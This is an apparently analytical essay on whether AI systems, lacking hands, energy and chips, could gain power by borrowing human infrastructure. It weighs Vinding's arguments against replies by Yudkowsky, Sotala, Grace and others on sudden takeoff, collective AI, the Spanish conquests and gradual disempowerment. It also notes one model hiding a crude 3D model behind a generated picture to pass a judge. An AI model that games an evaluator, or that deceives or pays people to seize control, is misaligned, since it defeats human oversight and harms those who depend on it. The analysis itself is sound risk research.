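| Model | Expert exam questions | Reading charts | Freelance projects | Simulated robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6 | 44.8 | 17.9 | 27.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2 | 71.0 | 20.8 | 29.8 |
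| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 21.3 | 39.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 41.3 | 64.9 |

GPT-6 Astra reads charts almost as well as Fable 5.2 but completes only half as many freelance projects. The models rank in the same order on freelance projects and simulated robot tasks. This hints that both depend on a common skill, perhaps finding and correcting mistakes over many steps, but four models are too few to establish that.

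### Laboratories and robots

Electronics is the simplest example of an AI needing other people's resources to complete its work. Claude designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reports that the prototypes worked without any changes to their circuits. Just over a year earlier, Anthropic's models could not reliably lay out a circuit board. But Claude could produce only the design files. Diode Computers, a company with a workshop, made the devices, as EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026) reports.

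In drug research, people supply far more of the work. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions on biology, scored 85.1 percent on a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. Its predecessor scored 79.1 percent. Designing such a protein can be a first step towards a drug, but a promising one still has to go through laboratory work, animal studies and several stages of trials in patients. If doctors need to know whether a drug is safe after two years of use, somebody usually has to take it for two years. More thinking doesn't shorten that wait, although better predictions might persuade regulators to require fewer trials.

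Results in robotics range from zero to more than 90 percent, depending on the task. The worst come from Robots' Last Exam, which tests AI in real jobs such as making milk tea and coffee. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero at handling objects, according to Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports some of the best results. Engineers used Claude to develop programs for eight tasks in advance, and a two-armed robot then ran each program 30 times without further help from the model. Preparing for a known task is evidently much easier than handling objects in a real workplace.

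*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, reports results between these extremes. The best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a test with real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of AI use, most of it spent on failed attempts, since a single attempt works out to about three minutes and $12.

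Progress has been fast on five unchanged tests that Playground has followed since January 2025. The best software succeeded at least 80 percent of the time on 17 percent of the tasks in August 2025, 25 percent a year later and 43 percent by November 2026. General-purpose language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

In August 2025 Anthropic asked employees with no robotics expertise to program a robot dog, and found that Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to it without help. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that less than a year later Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at every task the teams had completed. They add that language models are still far from solving robotics.

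### Which components AI systems have

The table sorts components by who supplies them. An AI system "borrows" a component if it can use it only while people provide it.

| Component | Position in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Has | Models follow written briefs and explain their work |
| Stored human knowledge | Has much of it | Models learn from what people have written, but much practical skill is unwritten |
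| Memory across tasks | Has in part | Models can work for days, but usually need saved notes to carry lessons to the next job |
| Cooperation among copies | Has | One model can direct more than a thousand others |
| Hands | Borrows | People build and maintain the robots, or do the work themselves |
| Energy | Borrows | People run the power stations and the grid |
| Chip production | Borrows | Models help to design hardware, but people run the factories |
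| Repair | Has for software, borrows for hardware | Models can find and fix faulty code, but technicians replace broken machines |
| Legal standing | Lacks | Companies own the models, sell access to them and sign the contracts |

Most of the components AI has can exist as data. Copying a language or a library of proofs takes almost no resources, whereas building each extra robot or power station takes material and time. Human evolution took far longer to produce language and accumulated knowledge than hands, but an AI system starts with language and knowledge and lacks the physical components that human ancestors had first.

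Cooperation among copies of one AI model is less valuable than you would expect from the number of copies. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or more than a thousand, which are AI workers that a lead model gives tasks to. In Henrich's model of culture, a large population helps because learners make different mistakes and a few of those are improvements. Copies of one AI model are likely to make similar mistakes, so adding more copies is likely to produce fewer improvements than adding different learners would.

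The freelance index provides some evidence that even different models share weaknesses. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human decisions on average for older models, then used it on two newer ones. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human judges passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an attractive picture from an image generator to disguise a crude 3D model of a bathroom. A judge has to open the 3D model in design software to catch this, which is also difficult for AI workers. Adding a critic still improved the work, but a thousand agents with the same weakness may all miss the same fault.

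Hands are also hard to classify, because a robot arm is a physical input but using it well is a cognitive skill. People supplied the arms in every test above, and most of the differences in results came from the software. Energy is similar. People supply a data centre's electricity, but halving the computation a model needs for a job in effect doubles that supply.

Legal standing may matter less than it seems, because an AI agent can act through the company or customer that uses it. For instance, it can draft a contract for a person to sign or order parts through a firm's account. But the company or customer can withdraw the agent's permission to act for them. Whether AI has this kind of borrowed access today also does not settle whether such access would be enough for a takeover.

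### Other explanations for the gap

AI may be good at mathematics because a checker can tell at once whether a proof is right. Developers can let a model try millions of proofs and reward the correct ones without paying anyone to read them. Judging freelance work is much more expensive. In the study by Mazeika and colleagues, human evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison. A developer who used an AI judge instead might reward a model for faking pictures.

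This explanation predicts nearly the same ranking as complementarity, since mathematics offers clear feedback and also needs few other inputs. Simulated robots help separate the two explanations. A computer can score them, and the latest Claude model more than doubled its predecessor's result. Training may explain much of this gain. Playground finds that models with better coding skills usually control robots better, but GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of beating a rival are about nine times what its coding scores predict. The company suspects that developers have begun training models specifically for robots, though its data cannot confirm this.

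Differences in feedback do not explain all of the AI results. The Center for AI Safety reports that AI models still could not transcribe music, even though a skilled professional can do it quickly, the result is fairly easy to check, and the task requires no physical labor or manufacturing. The models more likely failed because they could not process the audio well enough.

Firms adopt AI slowly because they need time to reorganise, and this delay can explain why national productivity has hardly moved. It can't explain why a robot fails at a task in a test, because the robot tests, like the freelance index, measure what a system can do once somebody has set it up.

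The evidence best supports the explanation that models lack some cognitive skills. Better models have scored much higher on unchanged tests, which would be unlikely if the robot's body were the main limit. Models also make serious mistakes when controlling simulated robots, which cannot fail because of a worn motor or a weak grip. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions but often misunderstood their surroundings in the simulations, where Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed these situations to bring out failures, so the rates are not typical.

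Defenders of the argument from intelligence can claim that much of the gap in physical tasks is a gap in thinking, which better models could close. Vinding can answer that the tests come with a robot, electricity and somebody to reset the table after each attempt. A model that passed every test would still need millions of robots to replace the world's manual workers, so the bottleneck would move from controlling robots to making them.

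The contrast between mathematics and practical work is also partly due to how people count results. News reports cover the proofs that succeed, and nobody publishes a full list of the problems on which AI has failed, whereas the freelance index counts every project. A fairer comparison would use a list of mathematical problems chosen in advance. The Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000, are close to that. Six of the seven were still open at the start of 2026, and by the end of November AI had helped to solve two of them, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. That is a third, compared with 41 percent of freelance projects.

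Those projects are far easier for people, but AI's success does not depend very closely on how hard a task is for people. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed at freelance projects that had taken professionals longer. A person who could help prove the Riemann hypothesis would easily notice that a video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, one of the errors in the first freelance study. It is therefore risky to infer from a model's best result that it has every skill a brilliant person would have.

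### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could test directly whether intelligence and equipment are complements by giving an older and a newer model the same tasks, once with ordinary equipment and once with better equipment. If they are, the newer model should gain more from the better equipment than the older one, as human players gained more than random bots from sharing information in the totem game. When the equipment is a robot, researchers could also have a person operate it by remote control. If the person succeeds at a task the AI fails, the AI lacks a skill, but if both fail, the problem is the robot.

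Robot results over the next year will also help show whether robots are limited more by their hardware or by their skill. Playground calculates that the best system will complete about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks by late 2027 if the pace since September continues, and about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. Success near nine in ten with today's arms would show that the main limit was skill. The faster forecast deserves some caution, because it extends three months of data by a year and comes from a company that sells robot evaluations. Earlier forecasts have also been too optimistic. Bhamidipaty and colleagues recall a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away.

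If feedback matters most, progress should depend on how easily a computer can check the result, whether or not the task is physical. Robots would learn to plug in cables and sort parts before models could reliably plan a company's strategy, which requires only thinking but takes years to judge. Complementarity predicts that reliable strategic planning would come first. If slow adoption matters most, firms would keep getting more out of AI for years even if the models stopped improving.

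Prices would show whether other inputs had become the bottleneck. The O-ring model implies that as thinking gets cheaper, whatever remains scarce becomes more valuable, so the pay of electricians, laboratory technicians and robot mechanics should rise faster than that of office workers. If robots could soon do those jobs, the increase would be brief.

Drug development is a good place to look for a lasting bottleneck. If AI multiplied the number of promising drugs but the number reaching patients each year hardly changed, trials would be the scarce input, as Vinding's view predicts. But if regulators came to trust AI predictions enough to drop some trials, thinking would have replaced an input that now seems essential.

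## Judging whether an AI must build the missing components or could use ours

Unlike early humans, an AI system starts in a world that already has factories, power stations and billions of skilled workers. This difference matters for the last part of Vinding's reply, which moves from how humans gained power to whether an AI could take it from them:

1. Human power depends on many components.
2. An AI system has some of these components and lacks others.
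3. An AI system cannot gain lasting control of the components it lacks while people object.
4. Greater cognitive ability will therefore not produce a takeover on its own.

The evidence on hands, culture and robots supports the first two premises. It does not support the third, because a component can be essential and still be easy to obtain. A surgeon who moves to a new city needs an operating theatre, but she can get a job at a hospital that has one instead of building her own.

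### Why intelligence might not be enough

In 2018 Vinding defended the third premise by challenging a prediction by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good expected the first machine far more intelligent than people to be the last invention they needed to make, since it could develop all later technology. Vinding argues that such a machine would have to either work alone and start from nothing, without the existing infrastructure, or take that infrastructure over without ruining the productivity of a system that people run. He finds neither plausible. He adds that human bodies heal themselves, whereas a broken computer depends on tools and technicians from across the economy, and that companies have little reason to change this.

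Vinding also considers the possibility that an AI system improves itself until it can overpower civilisation and control the future. He argues that Gloor's reasoning gives no grounds for thinking this more likely than about one in a thousand. The figure applies only to this scenario, not to all the risks of AI, and he does not derive it.

Multiplying the chances of gaining each component could lead to such a figure. If a takeover required ten components, and an AI had an even chance of gaining each one independently, its chance of gaining all ten would be 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. But the chances are not independent. Money buys labour, electricity and equipment, and authority over a large organisation brings all of these. If gaining any one component always brought the other nine, the probability would be one in two. The number of components therefore matters less than how easily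 an AI could use one to gain the rest.

François Chollet, who created a widely used software library for neural networks, made a similar case in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that improving the brain alone cannot make a mind arbitrarily more capable, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not raise a factory's output. A human brain in an octopus's body, he wrote, might not survive more than a few days. He added that if brains determined power, people with exceptional IQs would have taken over the world. He argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions.

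The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Technology has made modern humans far more powerful than their ancestors, and an AI's abilities likewise become power only when people give it access to things that matter. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to grant this access slowly in high-stakes fields, where institutions and regulators keep adoption decades behind invention. On this account, the third premise is true only if people keep refusing access, but companies often profit from granting it.

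### Steps that cannot be repeated

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), Vinding rejects as a false analogy the claim, often made by defenders of the argument from intelligence, that AI will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology, and he describes both as steps from zero to one. Once a species can predict the motion of the planets, it can only make those predictions slightly more accurate. Humans have also gone from using no energy beyond what they digested to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, so using more would not be another step from zero.

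Part of this argument is that people could, in principle, understand a superhuman AI. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people have sciences of the mind that would also apply to machines. Ramez Naam, the engineer who compared AI to Intel, points out that people can already calculate the limits of a computer as large as a solar system. These are good reasons to doubt that a superhuman AI would be incomprehensible in principle, but they are weak answers to the fear of losing control, because a club chess player can follow a grandmaster's explanation of every move and still lose every game to the grandmaster.

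Dominance also does not require one side to have a capacity that the other lacks entirely. The Spanish conquered Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century, although both sides had language, cities, farming and technology built up over many generations. Yudkowsky (2017) gives a peaceful example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. A person in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have recognised that it would cool a house, because nobody then knew how gas pressure affects temperature. Five centuries of accumulating knowledge produced that gap without any change in the human brain.

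An AI might produce a similar gap faster. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* agrees with Vinding that a species either accumulates culture or does not, but adds that AI could accumulate its own culture faster. Another commenter imagines being awake for only one day each month while everyone else carries on as usual, and expects to feel overwhelmed after a few such days. This comparison is convincing for software and scientific ideas, which can change a great deal in a month, but less so for mines and power stations.

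### How much room chess leaves above the best human

Vinding also doubts that the best humans are far below the maximum. He uses chess, where the Elo system rates players so that the difference between two ratings predicts their results. A player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have about 3,600. For a gap of 700 points, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^1.75), or 1.7 percent.

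A beginner has a rating of about 300, so the gap between a beginner and Carlsen is more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfect play. Vinding contrasts this with a common picture of intelligence that puts the average human at 98, Einstein at 100 and future AI hundreds of points higher. Computers needed more than four decades and about a million times more computing power to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion. Vinding concludes that the range of human ability is wide and that its upper end, in chess at least, is close to the limit of what is possible.

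But a small gap on the Elo scale can be a decisive advantage. An expected score of 1.7 percent means Carlsen might draw three or four games out of 100 and lose the rest. If a conflict between people and an AI were like chess, a 700-point advantage would be enough for the AI to win.

Chess also puts an unusually low limit on how much greater skill can help. Two players who avoid serious mistakes will usually draw, so even a perfect player can't reliably beat a careful opponent. The board game Go rarely ends in a draw, and the program AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against an earlier program that had beaten one of the world's best players.

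Vinding says chess does not represent every task, though he suspects people are also close to the maximum in abilities they evolved to have, such as dealing with one another. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), describes how this "headroom" varies between tasks. Noughts and crosses has none, because people already play it perfectly. Forks have very little, because existing ones already provide nearly all the benefit a fork can. Weather forecasting may have little because small disturbances grow until prediction becomes impossible. Grace expects much more headroom where thinking time limits the speed of work or where people use very inefficient methods, as they did in arithmetic before calculators.

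The argument from chess therefore does not extend to open-ended fields in general. Chess has fixed rules and moves, but an inventor can find an option that nobody knew was possible. Mathematics had enough room for improvement that AI could help prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, after people had failed to prove it since 1859. For everyday persuasion, Vinding may be right that no argument works much better than a skilled person's best. But an AI system could hold millions of private conversations at once, while a politician can hold only one.

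Chess players normally start with equal forces, and a grandmaster who begins without a queen can lose to a much weaker player. An AI without hands or power stations is in a similar position, except that it might be able to acquire what it lacks.

### The reply that the components already exist

Yudkowsky accepts Chollet's point that no mind works independently of its surroundings. But he argues that needing some experience and equipment doesn't mean an AI would need so much that it would be slow or harmless. He asks why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to control an octopus's body.

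Yudkowsky gives a similar answer to the point about people with exceptional IQs. All human brains have nearly the same size, speed and design, so we can learn little from the careers of the cleverest people about a mind that thinks a million times faster. Similarly, the fact that the cleverest chimpanzee could not build a rocket did not show that no human could reach the Moon. He also mentions a 1999 game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. He takes this as evidence that human minds combine inefficiently and that one better mind can defeat many others.

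These replies refute the idea that the limits of individual humans are the limits of any mind. They are weaker on physical components. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players after three days because it could play millions of games inside a computer, but running a copper mine can't be repeated that quickly. Kasparov's opponents had to agree on a single move every turn, a task poorly suited to a crowd, whereas people in an economy divide the work and each do the part they know.

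Yudkowsky also asks what an AI would still need from people if it could design molecular machines that build more machines. Such technology would end the AI's dependence on human industry. But this assumes the problem in dispute is already solved, because the AI would first need laboratories to develop the technology.

In *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, Sotala (2017) reviews Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence*. Vinding argues that AI systems would need the capabilities of a whole society to wipe out humanity, and that the easiest way to use those capabilities is to work peacefully with people. Sotala largely agrees, but he thinks the cooperation could be temporary. AI systems might trade with people at first because people are better at many things, but later they could trade mainly with one another.

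Sotala illustrates this with a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person. For an hour's work, it would wait what feels like an hour if it hired another such mind, but what feels like about six weeks if it hired a person. He adds that the advantage applies only to mental work, and that AI systems might as well order manufactured goods from people.

Vinding's book also points out that much of what people know is not written down. Workers on an oil rig learn by practice how to turn the right handles, and no manual contains everything they know. Sotala replies that this kind of knowledge is largely pattern recognition, which AI is good at, and that companies will install sensors and rebuild their workplaces to give AI the data it needs. His reply has proved accurate for software but less so for handling objects, since robots in late 2026 still failed at making milk tea. Companies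 would also be making these changes voluntarily, for profit, while people remain in charge.

Grace's treatment is the most balanced, because she accepts much of Vinding's view of history. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the world. Being twice as clever as any person would not by itself give an AI technology twice as good, though the AI could buy a larger share of the same technology. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, and even the mathematician John von Neumann could not have done that work quickly by himself.

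Grace nevertheless guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating. If so, the importance of shared knowledge could favour AI. She also describes an exception to her point about the Manhattan Project. Suppose the best mathematicians can solve problems up to difficulty level 9. Adding more of them may never produce a solution at level 10, so an AI only slightly better than the best individual could surpass all of humanity combined. This may be true of work that depends on one brilliant idea, but it is not true of building a reactor.

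Grace thinks much then depends on what people allow. An employee gains power from wages, legal rights and the trust of colleagues. AI systems usually receive no wages, because the income goes to their owners, and people have good reasons to distrust them. Grace knows of no reason why greater intelligence should always outweigh these disadvantages. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. That comparison has the weakness Yudkowsky identified, since it covers only very similar minds.

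In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest claims about borrowed components. They argue that an AI without hands can pay, persuade or deceive people who have them. One of their examples is an AI-run social media account whose admirers gave it cryptocurrency that came to be worth tens of millions of dollars. In their fictional takeover, the AI keeps people working in factories and power stations until it can replace them with machines. They admit they cannot predict how a real AI would win, but compare this with playing a strong chess program, where you can predict that you will lose without predicting its moves.

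The social media account shows that some people will help an AI for fun or profit, but not that the AI controlled the money, because its human developer could still decide how to spend it. The chess comparison is also weaker than it looks, because we can predict the result of a chess game only because both sides start with the same pieces and we have seen thousands of similar games.

Together, the replies show that Vinding's third premise is not always true. He asked how an AI could take over the infrastructure without ruining it. The people who run it might keep doing so under the AI's direction, whether for pay, because they believed what it told them, or because someone had put it in charge. None of the replies shows that enough people would cooperate for long enough, and those who cooperate for pay can stop when their interests change.

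### What the conquests of Mexico and Peru show

Small groups have sometimes taken control of large societies mainly by using what was already there. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec empire had millions of subjects, and many of them resented paying tribute to its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés could negotiate with them because an enslaved woman, Malintzin, spoke both Nahuatl, the language of the empire, and a Maya language that one of his men knew.

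The people of Tlaxcala, long-standing enemies of the Aztecs, became Cortés's most important allies. They mattered most after the Aztecs drove the Spanish out of Tenochtitlan in 1520, killing hundreds. Smallpox then struck the city and killed its new ruler. When Cortés besieged the city in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies.

In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in Peru. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother, which had probably started after an epidemic killed their father. He kept issuing orders from captivity, and his subjects collected a ransom of gold and silver for the Spanish. After executing him, the Spanish ruled for a time through Inca nobles. They later adapted the Inca system of compulsory labour to mine silver.

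These cases answer part of Vinding's dilemma. The Spanish did not have to build their own farms, roads and tax system, because they gained control of people who could command the existing ones. Whoever seizes the top of an institution can gain many components at once, especially when subordinates are used to obeying. But the takeover did considerable harm to production, because disease, war and forced labour killed a large part of the population. The conquerors still became rich.

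Yudkowsky and Soares compare people who face a superhuman AI with Aztecs who see a Spanish ship for the first time and cannot guess what a gun does. Surprise and better weapons helped the Spanish, but allies and disease probably mattered more at Tenochtitlan. The Spanish were also no more intelligent than the people they conquered. The conquests are therefore evidence that an outsider can borrow components, not that the more intelligent side will win. They even give Vinding some support, because the Spaniards' own advantages were horses, steel, ships and partial immunity to smallpox.

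The comparison is also biased, because people remember the conquests that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida, and only four survived. He had Spanish weapons too, but he found no empire to take over and no lasting allies. We don't know how many attempts failed for every one that succeeded, so we can't use the conquests to estimate how likely an AI takeover would be to succeed.

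An AI takeover looks harder than the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs in some ways. An AI would not bring an accidental epidemic with it, and people have discussed the danger for decades, whereas the Aztecs had never heard of Spain. In other ways it looks easier, because an AI already speaks every major language, can copy itself, and may hold positions that people gave it willingly. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join the Spanish against the Aztecs and could not foresee three centuries of Spanish rule. People who rely on an AI against a business rival or a hostile country might make a similar mistake.

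### One system rising suddenly

Vinding's argument is strongest against the scenario in which one AI system quickly overtakes everyone else, because that system would have to gain the use of many components before people or rival AI systems could respond. Vinding asks why one team's program should suddenly surpass everything its competitors and the rest of the economy have built, and compares the idea to a sports car appearing in the Stone Age. A commenter on Sotala's review argues that slow manufacturing and transport would also rule out a takeoff within minutes or days, and perhaps stretch it over decades.

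The scenario also requires intelligence to improve very fast. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) describes a model by Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in less than 18. Even if it doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Thorstad argues that research normally gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. A billion dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. His evidence is about human researchers, though, and an AI might not need a thousandfold lead to be dangerous.

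An AI could avoid the delay of building its own systems if people had already given it authority over theirs. An AI that managed a country's payments, power grid or weapons could cause a crisis without building any robots. Vinding's argument therefore counts much more against a sudden takeover by an AI that starts with little access than against one by an AI that people already depend on.

An AI's dependence on human infrastructure gives us less protection against damage than against lasting control. Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which would let an AI dominate the world completely, from a major one, which would only let it cause a catastrophe. An AI that wanted to rule would have to keep power stations and chip factories running, but one that did not care about its own future could cause a catastrophe without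 doing so.

### Many AI systems acting together

Vinding argues that humans are powerful as a collective and that no single machine could match that collective, but this objection doesn't apply to a large community of AI systems, which would also be a collective. Sotala describes a scenario by the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall in which such a community grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in ten years, more than tripling each year on average. Hall thinks people could not supervise it in real time, because a change in its shared ideas could spread around the world within minutes.

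AI systems could also share skills far more easily than people do. A human expert needs 20 to 30 years of upbringing and training, whereas anyone with enough hardware can copy a trained model in minutes. In Henrich's model, imperfect copying is the main obstacle to preserving a skill, and exact copies remove that obstacle. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the community would gain fewer new ideas from them.

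A larger group still needs chips, electricity and repairs. Hall's scenario requires hardware for billions of artificial workers, and people will have to build and power it until AI systems can do so themselves.

It is also unclear whether the systems would act together. Different companies own them and use them for competing purposes, and some would be working for people who wanted to stop a takeover. A commenter on Sotala's review suggests that AI could police other AI systems, which would remove a newcomer's speed advantage. That would help only if the policing systems were trustworthy. If most of them shared a hidden fault, they might fail together or help the system they were supposed to stop.

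Vinding's argument is therefore moderately strong here. The physical side of the AI economy can grow only as fast as someone builds it, which gives people time. But people might keep building the hardware as long as it is profitable, so the argument does not show that they would remain in control.

### Gradual transfer of control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to produce it and pass it on. If AI can fill all these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people, even if nobody intends harm.

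Oil states are a partial precedent, because a government that gets most of its money from oil needs less from its citizens and can often ignore them. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil, so this outcome is not inevitable, but Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area would spread to others. Companies that earned most of their income from AI could use it to influence laws, and those laws could allow further automation. Voting and consumer choice might not correct this, because people would have less money to spend and would increasingly get their information from AI. Any company or country that held back would risk losing to competitors that did not.

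In this scenario, the interdependence of components helps to explain how people lose control. People have power now partly because nothing works without them. As machines take over more tasks, the remaining human tasks become more valuable, as in the O-ring model, and the people who do them can stop everything by refusing to work. Human workers might therefore look most indispensable shortly before machines can do the last essential task too, at which point workers become unnecessary and lose that power.

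Corporations show how dependence on humans can restrain a powerful agent. Grace points out that the usual argument for an AI takeover would also seem to apply to corporations, which pursue goals, can do far more than any individual and do not fully share human values. One reason they have not taken over the world may be that they are made up of people, who can refuse orders, report crimes or resign. A corporation that replaced its staff with AI would lose that restraint, even if its legal status and owners stayed the same.

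Kulveit and colleagues' account also has weaknesses. Even if machines do all the work, people may still own them, vote and collect taxes. The result might be rule by a few wealthy owners, which would be bad for almost everyone but would not be an AI takeover unless the owners also lost the ability to direct or replace their machines. A gradual loss of control also may not happen against human wishes, because people would agree to most of the steps. It would still fit the definition of a takeover if they later wanted control back and could not get it.

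Slow adoption would not rule out this scenario. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that AI must therefore resemble earlier technologies. Electricity also spread gradually, but it could not manage the companies that used it, as AI might.

Vinding's argument is weakest here, and he might not disagree. In 2018 he wrote that the future will very plausibly not be controlled mostly by what we would recognise today as biological humans. He objected to focusing on a small set of AI systems that might decide everything. In 2020 he warned that the comparison with chimpanzees could lead people to neglect cultural and institutional change, which is where Kulveit and colleagues think the danger lies.

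### Warning time and the dependencies that matter

How long people have to respond depends on whether an AI has to build a component or only needs permission to use ours. A chip factory takes years to build and is hard to hide. An administrator can give an AI control of an existing factory's software in an afternoon, and people outside the company might not notice. The times in this table are rough judgements.

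| Scenario | What AI systems would need from people | Likely warning time |
|---|---|---|
| One system rising suddenly | Access to money, equipment and helpers before anyone responds | Years if it has to build its own industry, perhaps days if it already has wide access |
| Many systems acting together | Chips, energy and repairs on a growing scale | Probably years, as the AI economy grows |
| Gradual transfer of control | Only what people choose to hand over | Years or decades, but with no obvious moment to act |

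A long warning is useful only if people can make decisions fast enough. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI that can speed up research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years, along with a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions. Even if physical bottlenecks stretched that progress over twenty years, governments would have to deal with change five times as fast as usual.

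An AI's dependence on people restrains it only if three conditions hold: the AI can't soon find a substitute for what people supply, the suppliers can withdraw it, and withdrawing it wouldn't hurt people too much. Electricity meets the first condition today, since no data centre runs without it, but it may fail the third if hospitals, banks and food deliveries come to rely on AI in the same data centres. Manual labour often fails the second, because an AI that loses one helper can look for another among billions of people. Governments could restrict the supply of the most advanced chips much more easily than the supply of labour, because only a few companies can make them, but restricting new chips would not stop the ones already running.

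An AI that already has the hardware it needs probably depends most on permissions, such as the authority to spend money, sign contracts, change its own software or give orders to staff. People can revoke these without switching anything off, but only while somebody still knows how to do the AI's job. A grid operator could test whether its staff still know how by running the network without AI for one day each month.
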